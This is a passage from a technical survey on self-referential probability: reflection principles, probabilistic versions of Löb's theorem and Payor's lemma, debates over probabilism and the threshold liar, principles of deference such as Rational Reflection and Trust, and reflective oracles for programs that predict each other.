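An agent that satisfies the outer principle also cannot avoid the contradiction by treating the inner principle as a hypothesis and giving it a probability of, say, 1%.

Let C be the sentence "Pr is coherent and the inner principle holds". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K that is true exactly when Pr("if C then K") is below 1. The conditional restricts the liar sentence to cases where C is true, so the argument no longer needs C to be certain.

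1. Suppose P gives "if C then K" a probability below 1. By the outer principle, the agent is certain that Pr("if C then K") is below 1, which is equivalent to K. It is then certain of K, and so of "if C then K", which contradicts the supposition. Therefore "if C then K" has probability 1.
2. Now reason in T, assuming C, and suppose that Pr("if C then K") is below 1. By the inner principle, Pr gives this supposition probability 1. The supposition is equivalent to K, so by coherence Pr(K) = 1 and Pr("if C then K") = 1, which is a contradiction. So if C is true, Pr("if C then K") is 1 and K is false. T therefore proves "if C then not K".
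3. The agent is certain of "if C then K" and of "if C then not K". It is therefore certain that C is false, and P(C) = 0.

The result ruled out a plan for building more reflective agents. The plan was to start with an agent that gives C positive probability and condition on C, which means keeping only the cases in which C is true and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The new agent would be certain of C, and repeating the process might give it further trust in itself. But the conditional probability of φ given C is P(φ and C) divided by P(C), which is undefined because P(C) is 0. Evidence cannot raise P(C) either, because conditioning on a statement of positive probability leaves every sentence of probability 0 at 0.

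If the agent is certain of its own coherence, it must therefore be certain that the inner principle fails for some sentence, and it can name G as an example. The agent is certain that Pr(G) is below 1. By coherence, "Pr(G) is below 1" has the same probability as G, so the agent concludes that Pr assigns this statement a probability below 1. An outsider can see that P actually assigns it probability 1, so the agent is certain of a defect in its self-knowledge that it does not have.

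### Allowing an explicit error

The supposed defect is only infinitesimal, which suggests stating the inner principle with an error ε:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε") > 1 − ε

A researcher suggested an error of this kind while looking for a way around the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that trusts its future self puts off a task forever.

For fixed φ, a and b, and any rational ε > 0, the weakened principle follows from the outer principle. If the agent gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 0, it is certain that this condition fails, and so it is certain of the implication. If the probability is positive, the converse of the outer principle shows that P(φ) is at least a and at most b. P(φ) is then strictly between a − ε and b + ε, so by the outer principle the agent is certain that Pr(φ) is too. Applying the outer principle again makes the agent certain that Pr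 assigns "a − ε < Pr(φ) < b + ε" a probability above 1 − ε.

The agent needs to be certain of one sentence that covers all φ, a and b. Its certainty of every instance does not guarantee this, because an agent that satisfies the outer principle gives probability 0 to theories about the ordinary natural numbers, as Fallenstein proved. In the theories it considers possible, "for all φ" also covers nonstandard numbers that count as codes of sentences but do not encode any sentence we could write down. The proof for single sentences does not apply to these numbers.

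Christiano had an argument that the general version is impossible when ε is small. It uses a Lipschitz function with no approximate fixed point. The function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input, and every input differs from its output by more than some fixed amount. A liar paradox built from this function might rule out any belief accurate to within that amount. Brouwer's theorem rules out such a function for any finite number of sentences, so the argument presumably needs infinitely many.

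An example shows why infinity makes a difference. Let f act on infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1 that tend to 0 by doubling every entry, capping the results at 1, and then putting a 1 at the front. Suppose every entry of a sequence were within 0.1 of the corresponding entry of its output. The first entry would be at least 0.9. Doubling and capping it gives 1 as the second entry of the output, so the second entry of the sequence would also be at least 0.9, and likewise every later entry. The sequence would then not tend to 0, so f has no approximate fixed point of this accuracy. However, an agent's probabilities need not tend to 0, so this f does not itself provide a liar.

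Christiano never wrote the argument up in full. He thought it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle, and he asked for someone to check it. Another participant proposed letting ε vary with the sentence. The reply was that this might work, but no one had a good rule for choosing the errors. So only the version for single sentences has a proof. The version for all sentences at once has neither a construction nor a complete impossibility proof, whether ε is fixed or varies.

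### Löb's theorem fails for degrees of belief

By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ whenever it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". A probabilistic analogue would replace provability with a probability of at least some threshold, such as 0.9. If the agent were certain of "if Pr(φ) is at least 0.9, then φ", it would have to be certain of φ.

The analogue is false, and 0=1 is a counterexample. The agent gives 0=1 probability 0, so by the outer principle it is certain that Pr(0=1) is below 0.9. It is therefore certain of "if Pr(0=1) is at least 0.9, then 0=1", because the condition is false, even though it is also certain that 0=1 is false. Any threshold above 0 gives the same result. The counterexample does not carry over to PA, because PA cannot prove that it does not prove 0=1.

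Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still limits what such an agent can know about its proofs. The theory of Cieśliński and colleagues proves that Pr(0=1) = 0. Suppose a consistent extension of it, with axioms that a program can list, also proved "if this theory proves φ, then Pr(φ) = 1" for every φ. The case where φ is 0=1 would let the extension prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The extension therefore cannot prove the statement for every φ, although the statement should be true of it. Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether it could prove a weaker statement, that the probability of φ, given that the theory proves φ, is 1.

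### The step that breaks

Löb's proof breaks where the agent moves from a belief to a belief about that belief. Suppose this move always loses 0.01, meaning that if Pr(φ) is at least r, then Pr assigns at least 0.99 to the statement that Pr(φ) is at least r − 0.01. Suppose also that the agent is certain of "if Pr(Q) is at least 0.8, then Q". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if Pr(L) is at least 0.9, then Q". The agent can reason as follows.

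1. Suppose Pr(L) is at least 0.91.
2. Then "Pr(L) is at least 0.9" has probability at least 0.99.
3. L and the statement "Pr(L) is at least 0.9" together imply Q. L is false with probability at most 0.09, and the statement is false with probability at most 0.01. So Pr(Q) is at least 0.90.
4. Since 0.90 is more than 0.8, Q is true.

The agent has shown that Q is true if Pr(L) is at least 0.91, but to establish L it must show that Q is true if Pr(L) is at least 0.90. Reducing the margin to 0.0001 would leave a gap between 0.90 and 0.9001, and only a margin of zero would close it. With no margin, the agent could establish L. The outer principle would then make the agent certain that Pr(L) is at least 0.90, and therefore certain of Q. Taking Q to be 0=1 gives a contradiction. So a coherent agent that satisfies the outer principle and is certain of its own coherence cannot also be certain that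 the move needs no margin. The inner principle is a claim that no margin is needed, stated for open intervals.

The outer principle itself does not have this problem for strict inequalities. If P(L) is above 0, the agent is certain that Pr(L) is above 0. In *Meditations on Löb's Theorem and Probabilistic Logic*, Quinn Maurmann (2014) used this to construct a different version of the proof, hoping to settle the probabilities of truth-tellers, sentences that are true exactly when their own probability is above some threshold. Maurmann takes any sentence θ and lets L be equivalent to "if Pr(L) is above 0, then Pr(θ) = 1". Suppose P(L) is above 0. The agent is then certain that Pr(L) is above 0, so it gives "Pr(θ) = 1" at least the probability of L, which is positive. By the converse of the outer principle, P(θ) = 1. So if P(L) is above 0, then P(θ) = 1.

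This is L with P in place of Pr, but that does not force the agent to accept L. Accepting L would require it to be certain of θ, whatever θ is. The outer principle makes the agent certain only of facts about P that small changes in the probabilities would leave true, and this fact is not always one of them. If P(θ) is below 1, P(L) must be exactly 0, and the slightest increase in P(L) would make the implication false. The agent is then certain that Pr(L) is above 0 but below every positive fraction, which makes L false. Changing the inequalities in L does not help, because one step of the proof needs "Pr(L) is above 0" to be a strict inequality and another needs it to be non-strict.

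The aim of settling truth-tellers was also out of reach for any such theorem, because self-describing assignments can disagree about the same truth-teller.

The failure of Löb's theorem removes one obstacle to self-trust but isn't enough to establish it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cautioned in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had found a computable version of the theory and shown how a self-modifying agent would use it. Even the ideal agent cannot fully trust its own high probabilities. If G is now the threshold liar with p = 0.9, the statement "if Pr(G) is at least 0.9, then G" is equivalent to G itself, so the agent gives it a probability of only 0.9.

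### A weaker lemma that survives

Löb's proof also requires the agent to combine beliefs, which loses precision too. If "A" and "if A then B" each have probability above 0.9, we can conclude only that B has probability above 0.8. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski, 2023) gives the general rule that a threshold of c falls to 2c − 1. If we start from A and chain nine implications, each with probability above 0.9, we can conclude only that the final sentence has probability above 0.

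Payor's lemma is related to Löb's theorem and avoids both losses. Here Bφ means "Pr(φ) is above c", where c is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1. By the lemma, if one can prove "if B(if Bx then x), then x", one can prove x.

1. "If x, then (if Bx then x)" is a tautology.
2. The second part of a provable implication is at least as probable as the first. So if Bx, then B(if Bx then x).
3. Together with the assumption of the lemma, this proves "if Bx then x".
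4. A provable sentence has probability 1, so B(if Bx then x).
5. By the assumption again, x.

No step of the proof requires a belief about a belief to be as strong as the original belief, and none combines two uncertain beliefs. Demski was unsure whether the probability axioms behind the proof, including one for the probability of "A or B", were consistent. They are, because the 2022 theory of Cieśliński and colleagues is consistent and contains or proves all of them.

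Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argued that the lemma applies to Christiano's agent by treating "has probability 1" and "is provable" as interchangeable. Demski objected that they are not. The threshold liar with p = 1 has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its core intuitions.

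The lemma holds for this agent if we replace "provable" with "certain" throughout and assume that the agent is certain of its own coherence. Step 2 follows from that assumption because the implication in step 1 is a tautology. Step 4 follows from the outer principle because an agent that is certain of a sentence is also certain that the sentence's probability is above c. The agent is therefore certain of x, but this does not in general make x true.

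In Kumar's application, x does turn out to be true. Several agents each choose whether to cooperate, and E is the sentence that all of them do. Each agent cooperates if it gives "if BE then E" a probability above its own threshold, and c is the highest of these thresholds. Because the argument uses one symbol for everyone's beliefs, the agents must in effect share the same probabilities. If they are certain that they all follow the cooperation rule, then by the lemma they are also certain of E, and so of "if BE then E". Every agent's condition is then met, so they all cooperate if they act on their actual probabilities.

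## Believers who are unsure of their own credences

A credence is a degree of belief, and probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued that the threshold liar gives us a reason to abandon probabilism. Christiano and his co-authors, writing in the same year, kept the laws of probability and gave up exact self-knowledge, while Caie considered giving up those laws to keep exact self-knowledge.

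The problem can arise without Gödel's code numbers. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't fake her level of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below ½. If she knows all this, the sentence "Alice gets the promotion" works like a threshold liar with p = ½.

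### Caie's argument from introspection

The argument has three premises. The third follows the formulation in Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*.

1. Rational credences obey the laws of probability. In particular, provably equivalent sentences have the same credence, and the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
2. There is a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "Pr(G) is below ½".
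3. A rational agent can be sensitive to her own credences. If her credence in a sentence is at least ½, she is more than 50% confident that it is, and if it is below ½, she is more than 50% confident that it is below ½.

Suppose such an agent's credence in G is at least ½. She is then more than 50% confident that her credence in G is at least ½, which is equivalent to "not G". So her credence in "not G" is above ½ and her credence in G is below ½, a contradiction. Suppose instead that her credence in G is below ½. She is then more than 50% confident that her credence in G is below ½, which is equivalent to G. So her credence in G is above ½, which is also a contradiction.

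Caie's premise doesn't require the agent to be certain of anything about herself, since 51% confidence would be enough. But as Schechter points out, she still has to discriminate perfectly between credences above and below ½. The agent that Christiano and his co-authors constructed fails to do this only at the boundary. It gives G probability ½ and gives "Pr(G) is at least ½" a probability of exactly ½, but the premise requires more than ½.

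One could try to deny the second premise. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that someone in Alice's position should never believe that her promotion depends on her doubt, because a rational person cannot regard herself as an anti-expert, someone whose opinions tend to be the opposite of the truth. This reply may work for Alice, but the equivalence for G is provable in arithmetic.

Banning self-referential sentences would exclude too much. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, a candidate named Smith declares a lack of confidence in everything the next Prime Minister says that day. Smith then wins the election, so the remark was about Smith's own credence in that same remark, which no one could have known from its grammar.

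### Caie's argument from accuracy

Caie also questioned the standard defence of probabilism, which says that whenever someone's credences break the laws of probability, other credences that obey those laws are closer to the truth in every possible world. This comparison assumes that the world stays the same whichever credences we adopt. In Alice's case the world depends on her credences, so Caie proposed judging credences only by their accuracy in the world that would be actual if the agent adopted them.

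We can find what this rule recommends for G and "not G" by adding the squared distances of the two credences from the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the agent's credence in G is ½, G is false, so the best credence in "not G" is 1 and the total error is (½)² + 0 = 0.25. Every other pair of credences has a larger error, so the rule recommends this pair, which adds up to 1.5. Among pairs that add up to 1, the best is ½ and ½, with an error of 0.5.

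In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie* (2015), Campbell-Moore argues, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, that probabilism is not to blame for the failure of introspection, because Caie's accuracy rule makes introspection fail as well. For example, suppose the boss will promote Alice unless she is at least 50% confident of the promotion and also more than 60% confident that she is that confident. Alice does best under Caie's rule by being certain of the promotion but only 60% confident that she is at least 50% confident of it. She then gets the promotion, and her total error on the two questions is 0.4² = 0.16. Any other pair of credences gives a larger error, whether or not she gets the promotion.

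Campbell-Moore's thesis adds that the accuracy rule can require negative credences. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when one's credence in it is above −0.1 and below ½. The most accurate credence is −0.1, which makes the sentence false and leaves a squared error of 0.01. The required credences also depend on how we measure error. One error of 0.5 is worse than two errors of 0.3 if we add the squared errors, but better if we add the errors themselves. A parallel rule for betting, under which the agent minimises her guaranteed losses, can require different credences from the accuracy rule.

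These results count heavily against Caie's rule. It evaluates a credence by its effects on the world, as if adopting it were an action, so it can recommend a credence that no evidence supports. Campbell-Moore proposes that an agent should instead use her current credences to judge the accuracy of other credences. With squared error, an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability then always expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. The bookmaker can exploit any credence in G, and Campbell-Moore advises against using one's credences as betting odds in such a case.

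### Probabilities that are ranges

These replies defend probabilism against the argument from accuracy, but the three premises still contradict one another. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, proposes a way out based on Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. The model consists of possible worlds, and at each world the agent distributes probability over the worlds. Sentences then receive verdicts in stages:

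- A sentence that mentions neither truth nor probability gets its verdict at the first stage.
- "Pr(φ) is at least a" gets the verdict "yes" once the worlds where φ has a "yes" have a total probability of at least a.
- It gets a "no" once the worlds where φ has a "no" have a total probability above 1 − a.
- Otherwise it gets no verdict yet.

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and φ has a "yes" in the first, a "no" in the second and no verdict in the third. "Pr(φ) is at least 0.3" gets a "yes", because the first world alone contributes about 0.33. "Pr(φ) is at least 0.7" gets a "no", because even a "yes" in the third world would raise the total only to about 0.67. "Pr(φ) is at least 0.5" gets no verdict until φ has one in the third world.

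Ordinary beliefs about beliefs cause no difficulty. Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and someone draws one and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. The ball is blue. The first stage settles the colour of the ball in each world. The second settles that the agent's credence in "blue" is ½, and the third settles that she is certain of this.

Later stages never reverse a verdict, so the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another stage would add nothing. If we start with no verdicts, G never receives one, because its verdict depends on Pr(G), which depends on the verdicts for G. Its probability is therefore the whole range from 0 to 1. (With ranges, "below ½" and "not at least ½" are different claims, and G here uses the second.)

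Campbell-Moore then returns to classical logic by treating every undecided claim of the form "Pr(φ) is at least a" as false. In the resulting model, "Pr(G) is at least ½" is false, so G holds, although the model does not classify G as true.

Some agents are certain, at every world, of how they distribute probability over the worlds. If such an agent's credence in a sentence is at least a, she is certain that it is. The negative counterpart fails for G, because her credence in G is not at least ½ but she is not certain of this. Campbell-Moore reformulates introspection so that if it is *true* that Pr(φ) is not at least a, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) is not at least a. This version holds for every sentence, including G, where its condition is not met because the model does not classify "Pr(G) is not at least ½" as true. Campbell-Moore also considers dropping negative introspection for the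 troublesome sentences, but rejects this as unsystematic.

The drawback is that some laws of probability fail. The lower end of the range for "G or not G" is 0, and the upper end for "G and not G" is 1. Campbell-Moore therefore gives up classical probabilism for weaker laws that suit a non-classical logic.

| Proposal | Laws of probability | Introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Caie | Broken for some sentences | Kept for credences on either side of a threshold |
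| Christiano and co-authors | Kept | Kept only for open intervals |
| Campbell-Moore | Weakened to laws for ranges | Kept only for claims that the model classifies as true |

### Suspending judgment

A variant in Campbell-Moore's thesis represents the agent's state by a set of probability assignments instead of a range for each sentence. Every assignment obeys the classical laws, so each gives "G or not G" probability 1. Suppose one assignment in the set gives G probability 0 and another gives it probability 1. If the first describes the agent's credence, G is true and should have probability 1. If the second does, G is false and should have probability 0. Revising both values swaps them, so the pair stays the same. An agent who tried to hold just one of them would alternate between the two forever.

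Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for a set of this sort on different grounds. Alongside plain belief and disbelief, we recognise suspended judgment, which Bowen argues is the rational attitude to a probabilistic liar. Imprecise credences of the kind just described represent this attitude. Suspending judgment is not the same as having a credence of 0.5, as Bowen argued in a 2023 talk at the University of St Andrews' *Epistemology Current Themes Seminar*. The difference matters for G because a credence of exactly 0.5 makes G false, and an agent who knew she had that credence could conclude that G is false.

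The proposal faces its own version of the liar paradox, which Bowen calls a revenge problem. Suppose a sentence R is true exactly when the agent either gives R a credence below ½ or suspends judgment about it. If she suspends judgment and knows it, she can infer that R is true. If her credence is high, R is false, and if it is low, R is true. Bowen responds that it can be indeterminate which attitude the agent has. But a blurred attitude avoids paradox only as long as the agent cannot describe it exactly, and moving from suspended judgment to indeterminate attitudes removes one exact description at a time. The faulty instrument in the ramp example had the same limitation.

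In the thesis *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences* (2023), Bowen considers what to believe about indeterminate matters in general. Bowen starts from a gap between two familiar norms, which call for high credence in propositions one is certain are true and low credence in propositions one is certain are false. Neither norm covers indeterminate propositions. Bowen defends a pluralist answer, on which more than one attitude toward them can be appropriate.

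### What axioms for credence can keep

In a 2024 paper in the *Review of Symbolic Logic*, Cieśliński and colleagues keep classical logic and a single number for each sentence. Their basic theory is the one described earlier that cannot have introspection among its axioms. They call it type-free because its probability symbol applies to sentences containing that symbol.

They had to choose between two principles that are natural for truth. Necessitation is the rule that if the theory proves φ, it also proves that Pr(φ) = 1. Factivity is the axiom that if Pr(φ) = 1, then φ. A theory cannot have both because of the threshold liar with p = 1, a sentence G that is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1. If Pr(G) were 1, then G would hold by factivity, and Pr(G) would be below 1. So the theory proves that Pr(G) < 1, and therefore proves G. Necessitation then gives Pr(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

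Cieśliński and colleagues keep necessitation and drop factivity. Dropping factivity is much easier to accept for credence than for truth, because someone can be rationally certain of something false. They also reject regularity, the principle that only necessary truths deserve credence 1, because it would bring factivity back.

A second choice is whether to require countable additivity, which says that the credence that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the numbers up to n has it. The stronger of Cieśliński and colleagues' two theories requires this. It is consistent, but for some property it proves that some number has it and also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not. They consider this almost as bad as an outright contradiction. The weaker theory, which requires only finite additivity, has an interpretation in the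 ordinary natural numbers on which all its theorems are true, and it proves no new mathematics.

The agent with the outer reflection property violates this form of countable additivity because it is certain that the liar with p = 1 has a probability infinitesimally below 1. Campbell-Moore's ranges satisfy a version of the condition if the probabilities over worlds are countably additive, which is an advantage of using ranges instead of exact values.

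A similar choice arises in the standard logics of all-or-nothing belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, observes that any such logic yields Löb's theorem if it has self-referential sentences, necessitation, the ability to combine beliefs, and positive introspection, the axiom that an agent who believes φ believes that she believes it. The most common logic of belief, KD45, has the last three, plus an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. By that axiom, "if the agent believes 0=1, then 0=1" is a theorem, and by necessitation the agent believes it. If self-referential sentences are added, Löb's theorem then implies that she believes 0=1, which the axiom rules out. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker sets of axioms from which Löb's theorem does not follow. The theory of Cieśliński and colleagues also has necessitation and the ability to combine beliefs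 for credence 1, but it lacks positive introspection.

### Deferring to credences one does not know

In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, Roush argues that even a gross failure to know one's own beliefs need not expose one to a sure loss. This addresses the worry that a rational agent who is unsure of her own credences is open to exploitation. Roush's examples include implicit bias, where doubt about what one believes can even be an advantage. This leaves open how such an agent should use what she does learn about her credences.

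Let P be the agent's credences, and let Pr now stand for the credences that are right for someone with her evidence. If she is rational, the two are the same, but she may not know it. The principle called Rational Reflection is that, given that the right credence in A is x, she should believe A to degree x:

P(A | Pr(A) = x) = x

This can fail even without self-referential sentences. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, w1 and w2, and the right credences depend on which of them is actual:

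| | If w1 is actual | If w2 is actual |
|---|---|---|
| Right credence in w1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Right credence in w2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose w1 is the actual world and the agent is rational, so P(w1) = 0.6. If she learns that the right credence in w1 is 0.6, she can infer that she is in w1, because in w2 it would be 0.4. Her credence in w1 should then be 1, but Rational Reflection requires 0.6.

Elga diagnosed the mistake in 2013. The agent learns what her credence should have been *before* she received this information. She should first adopt that credence and then take account of the information itself, which may move her away from it. Elga's replacement, New Rational Reflection, builds in the second step:

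P(A | the right credences are F) = F(A | the right credences are F)

In the example, let F be the credences that are right in w1. Both sides of the equation are credences in w1 given that w1 is actual, so both are 1. The same reasoning shows that the principle holds for w2.

However, New Rational Reflection allows too much. If the two columns of the table are swapped, the right credence in w1 is 0.4 when w1 is actual and 0.6 when w2 is, so the evidence favours whichever world is not actual. Both sides of Elga's equation are still 1 for the world that the credences reveal. The principle therefore permits the agent to defer to credences that she knows to be misleading.

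Kevin Dorst proposed a principle in 2020, later developed with co-authors, that excludes this. In its simple form, Trust means that learning that the right credence is at least t should leave the agent with a credence of at least t:

P(A | Pr(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

In the original example, Trust holds when A is w1. If t is at most 0.4, the condition holds in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing and her credence stays at 0.6. If t is above 0.4 and at most 0.6, the condition holds only in w1, so her credence rises to 1. If t is above 0.6, the condition is impossible and the principle does not apply. By symmetry, Trust also holds for w2, and it holds if w2 is the actual world. Trust fails if the columns are exchanged, because the right credence in w1 is then at least 0.6 only in w2, and learning that it is at least 0.6 reduces the agent's credence in w1 to 0.

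The example also shows that an agent who doubts which credence is right should not simply average the possibilities. With credence 0.6 in w1, she expects the right credence in w1 to be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she moved to 0.52, the same calculation would give 0.504, then about 0.501, approaching ½. David Hume raised the related worry that doubt about one's credence seems to lower it, and that doubt about that doubt seems to lower it further. *Knowledge of One's Own Credences* (2025) calls this erosion. Trust lets the agent stay at 0.6 despite her doubt.

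### Liars for the reflection principles

The two-world example contains no liar sentence, and adding one creates problems for all three principles. Rational Reflection is inconsistent with the basic theory of Cieśliński and colleagues. Let G be the liar with p = 1. Conditional on Pr(G) = 1, G is false, but Rational Reflection requires the agent to be certain of G. She must therefore give "Pr(G) = 1" probability 0, which makes her certain of G. The theory can prove that she is certain of G, so by necessitation she must also give "Pr(G) = 1" probability 1, which contradicts the probability 0 she already gives it.

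The result also affects deference over time. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that an agent should defer to her future credences in this way. Cieśliński and colleagues show that if such an agent's credences will not change, she cannot be certain of this.

One might hope that the weaker principles escape. Schechter shows that they do not, because they have a very modest consequence in common:

P(A and Pr(A) = 0) = 0

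Trust implies that a rational agent gives no credence to the combination "A is true, but the right credence in A is 0". New Rational Reflection also implies this if there are only countably many candidates for the right credences. Schechter takes P and Pr to be the same. Let L be a sentence provably equivalent to "Pr(L) = 0".

1. By the modest principle, "L and Pr(L) = 0" has credence 0.
2. This sentence is equivalent to "L and L", and so to L. Therefore Pr(L) = 0.
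3. But that is what L states, so we have proved L.
4. A rational agent does not give credence 0 to something with a proof. So Pr(L) is not 0, a contradiction.

The argument uses almost no logic beyond the behaviour of "and", so the usual ways of weakening logic to block the liar paradox do not obviously help. Schechter discusses several replies, each of which has a drawback. We could reject the modest principle, but then there would be little hope for any principle of this kind. We could say that L has no rational credence, but L seems meaningful. Or we could accept the contradiction about L, but a variant of the argument proves that every sentence has credence 1.

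A further reply draws on the agent that Christiano and his co-authors constructed, which satisfies the modest principle for every sentence. If P(A) is above 0, the outer reflection principle makes the agent certain that Pr(A) is above 0, and if P(A) is 0, the combination has probability 0 anyway. The agent assigns L probability 0. As with the inner reflection principle, the contradiction arises only if the agent is certain that its own credences satisfy the modest principle. The agent avoids the contradiction because it satisfies the principle without being certain that it does. Schechter anticipates an objection to using the principle in proofs, but replies that its defenders regard it as something like a conceptual truth, which a rational agent should be able to use. On that view, leaving the agent unsure of the principle gives up part of what its defenders wanted.

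Even this reply does not save Trust in full. Let G be true exactly when Pr(G) is below ½, where Pr can be the right credences, an expert's or the agent's own future ones. If Pr(G) is at least ½, G is false, so the agent's credence in G given that condition is 0, but Trust requires it to be at least ½. She can avoid this violation only by giving the condition probability 0. But then she is certain that Pr(G) is below ½, and so certain of G. Trust applied to "not G" requires her credence in G, given that Pr(G) is at most ½, to be at most ½, yet it is 1. So no agent whose credences obey the laws of probability can satisfy Trust for this sentence, whether or not she believes the principle. Campbell-Moore gives a closely related proof for deference to experts. This argument does not refute New Rational Reflection, because once the agent learns all the right credences, G is settled on both sides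 of the equation. The difficulty for Trust comes from its sharp threshold. A self-trust theorem for logical inductors, which resembles Trust, avoids the difficulty by making the threshold gradual.

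## Oracles that answer at random on borderline questions

A sharp threshold causes no contradiction if chance decides what happens exactly at the threshold. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this idea to let computer programs predict one another and themselves. No ordinary program can predict the output of every program, because we could then write a program that predicts its own output and does the opposite. The paper therefore gives programs access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no calculation could settle. A reflective oracle can handle programs that use it because it answers some questions at random, whereas a halting oracle cannot in general predict programs that use a halting oracle.

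### Two conditions on the answers

The programs can flip coins, so each has some chance of outputting 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It stands for the question "Is the chance that M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may itself query the same oracle. Suppose M is sure to halt and to output either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

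- If the chance that M outputs 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers yes with probability 1.
- If the chance that M outputs 1 is less than p, the oracle answers no with probability 1.

When the chance is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer yes with any probability. That probability is fixed for each query, but separate calls are independent, even if they repeat the same query.

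For programs that may run forever, the second condition applies only when the chance that M does *not* output 0 is less than p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, also require a single cutoff q between these limits. The oracle answers yes below q, no above q and at random only at q itself. If q is 0.4, the oracle in effect treats M as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This divides the 20% chance that M never stops equally between the two outputs, but any other division would also be allowed.

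A program can use the oracle to estimate the probability that M outputs 1, to any precision. It starts with p = ½, keeps the upper half of the range after a yes and the lower half after a no, and repeats with the midpoint of the remaining range. If a query hits the exact value, the answer may be random, but that value is an endpoint of both halves, so it stays in the range either way. After ten queries the remaining range is less than 0.001 wide.

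No program can reliably tell whether the chance is exactly p. If M is sure to halt and repeated queries give both answers, the chance must be p. But the oracle may also give the same answer every time when the chance is p, so a run of identical answers never rules that out. The outer reflection principle has the same limitation.

### The liar program

A program can obtain its own code by a standard construction that serves the same purpose as the diagonal lemma. Let M be a program that queries the oracle about (M, 0.8), then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

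1. Suppose 1 − r is above 0.8. The oracle must then always answer yes, so M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − r is below 0.8. The oracle must then always answer no, so M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r is exactly 0.8, and r is 0.2. Neither condition applies at this value, so the oracle is free to answer yes with probability 0.2.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this query 20% of the time, and M outputs 1 in 80% of its runs. In the version that Fallenstein and colleagues describe, p is 0.5 and the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability.

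So 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if M outputs 1. Even a bookmaker who knew all the exact probabilities could not profit from the ticket without predicting the individual random answers, whereas with Christiano's self-describing assignment, knowing the probabilities would be enough.

Repeating the query does not bring the paradox back. Suppose a program queries the oracle twice about itself, again with p = 0.8, and outputs 1 if and only if both answers are no. By the same reasoning, (1 − r)² must be 0.8, so r, the probability that the oracle answers yes, is about 0.106.

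### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof starts from two lists of numbers. One gives the probability of a yes for every query, and the other gives every program's chance of outputting 1. For any such pair of lists, the proof specifies which revised lists are acceptable:

- The revised probability of a yes is 1 if the listed chance for M is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p.
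- The revised chance for a program depends on its next step. After a step of ordinary calculation, it is the listed chance for the program in its new state. For a coin flip or an oracle call, it is the average over the two possible new states, weighted by their probabilities. For a program that has just output 1 or 0, it is 1 or 0.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then shows that some pair of lists is an acceptable revision of itself. In this pair, for any number of steps, each program's listed chance is at least the probability that it outputs 1 within those steps and at most the probability that it does not output 0 within them. If a program is sure to halt with 0 or 1, these two bounds approach each other as the number of steps grows, so the listed chance equals the probability that it outputs 1.

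### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary programs that know each other's code. If each tries to choose by simulating the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

Game theory's usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads with probability ½. But this theory requires an explicit list of the players and treats them as a special kind of object. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the players to be ordinary programs running inside the world program.

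Their agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. A second program, E, simulates the world once with each action and then flips a weighted coin, so that it outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

This is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about (E, ½), then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The answer can be random only when the two actions are equally good, so the oracle's imprecision never lowers the agent's expected utility.

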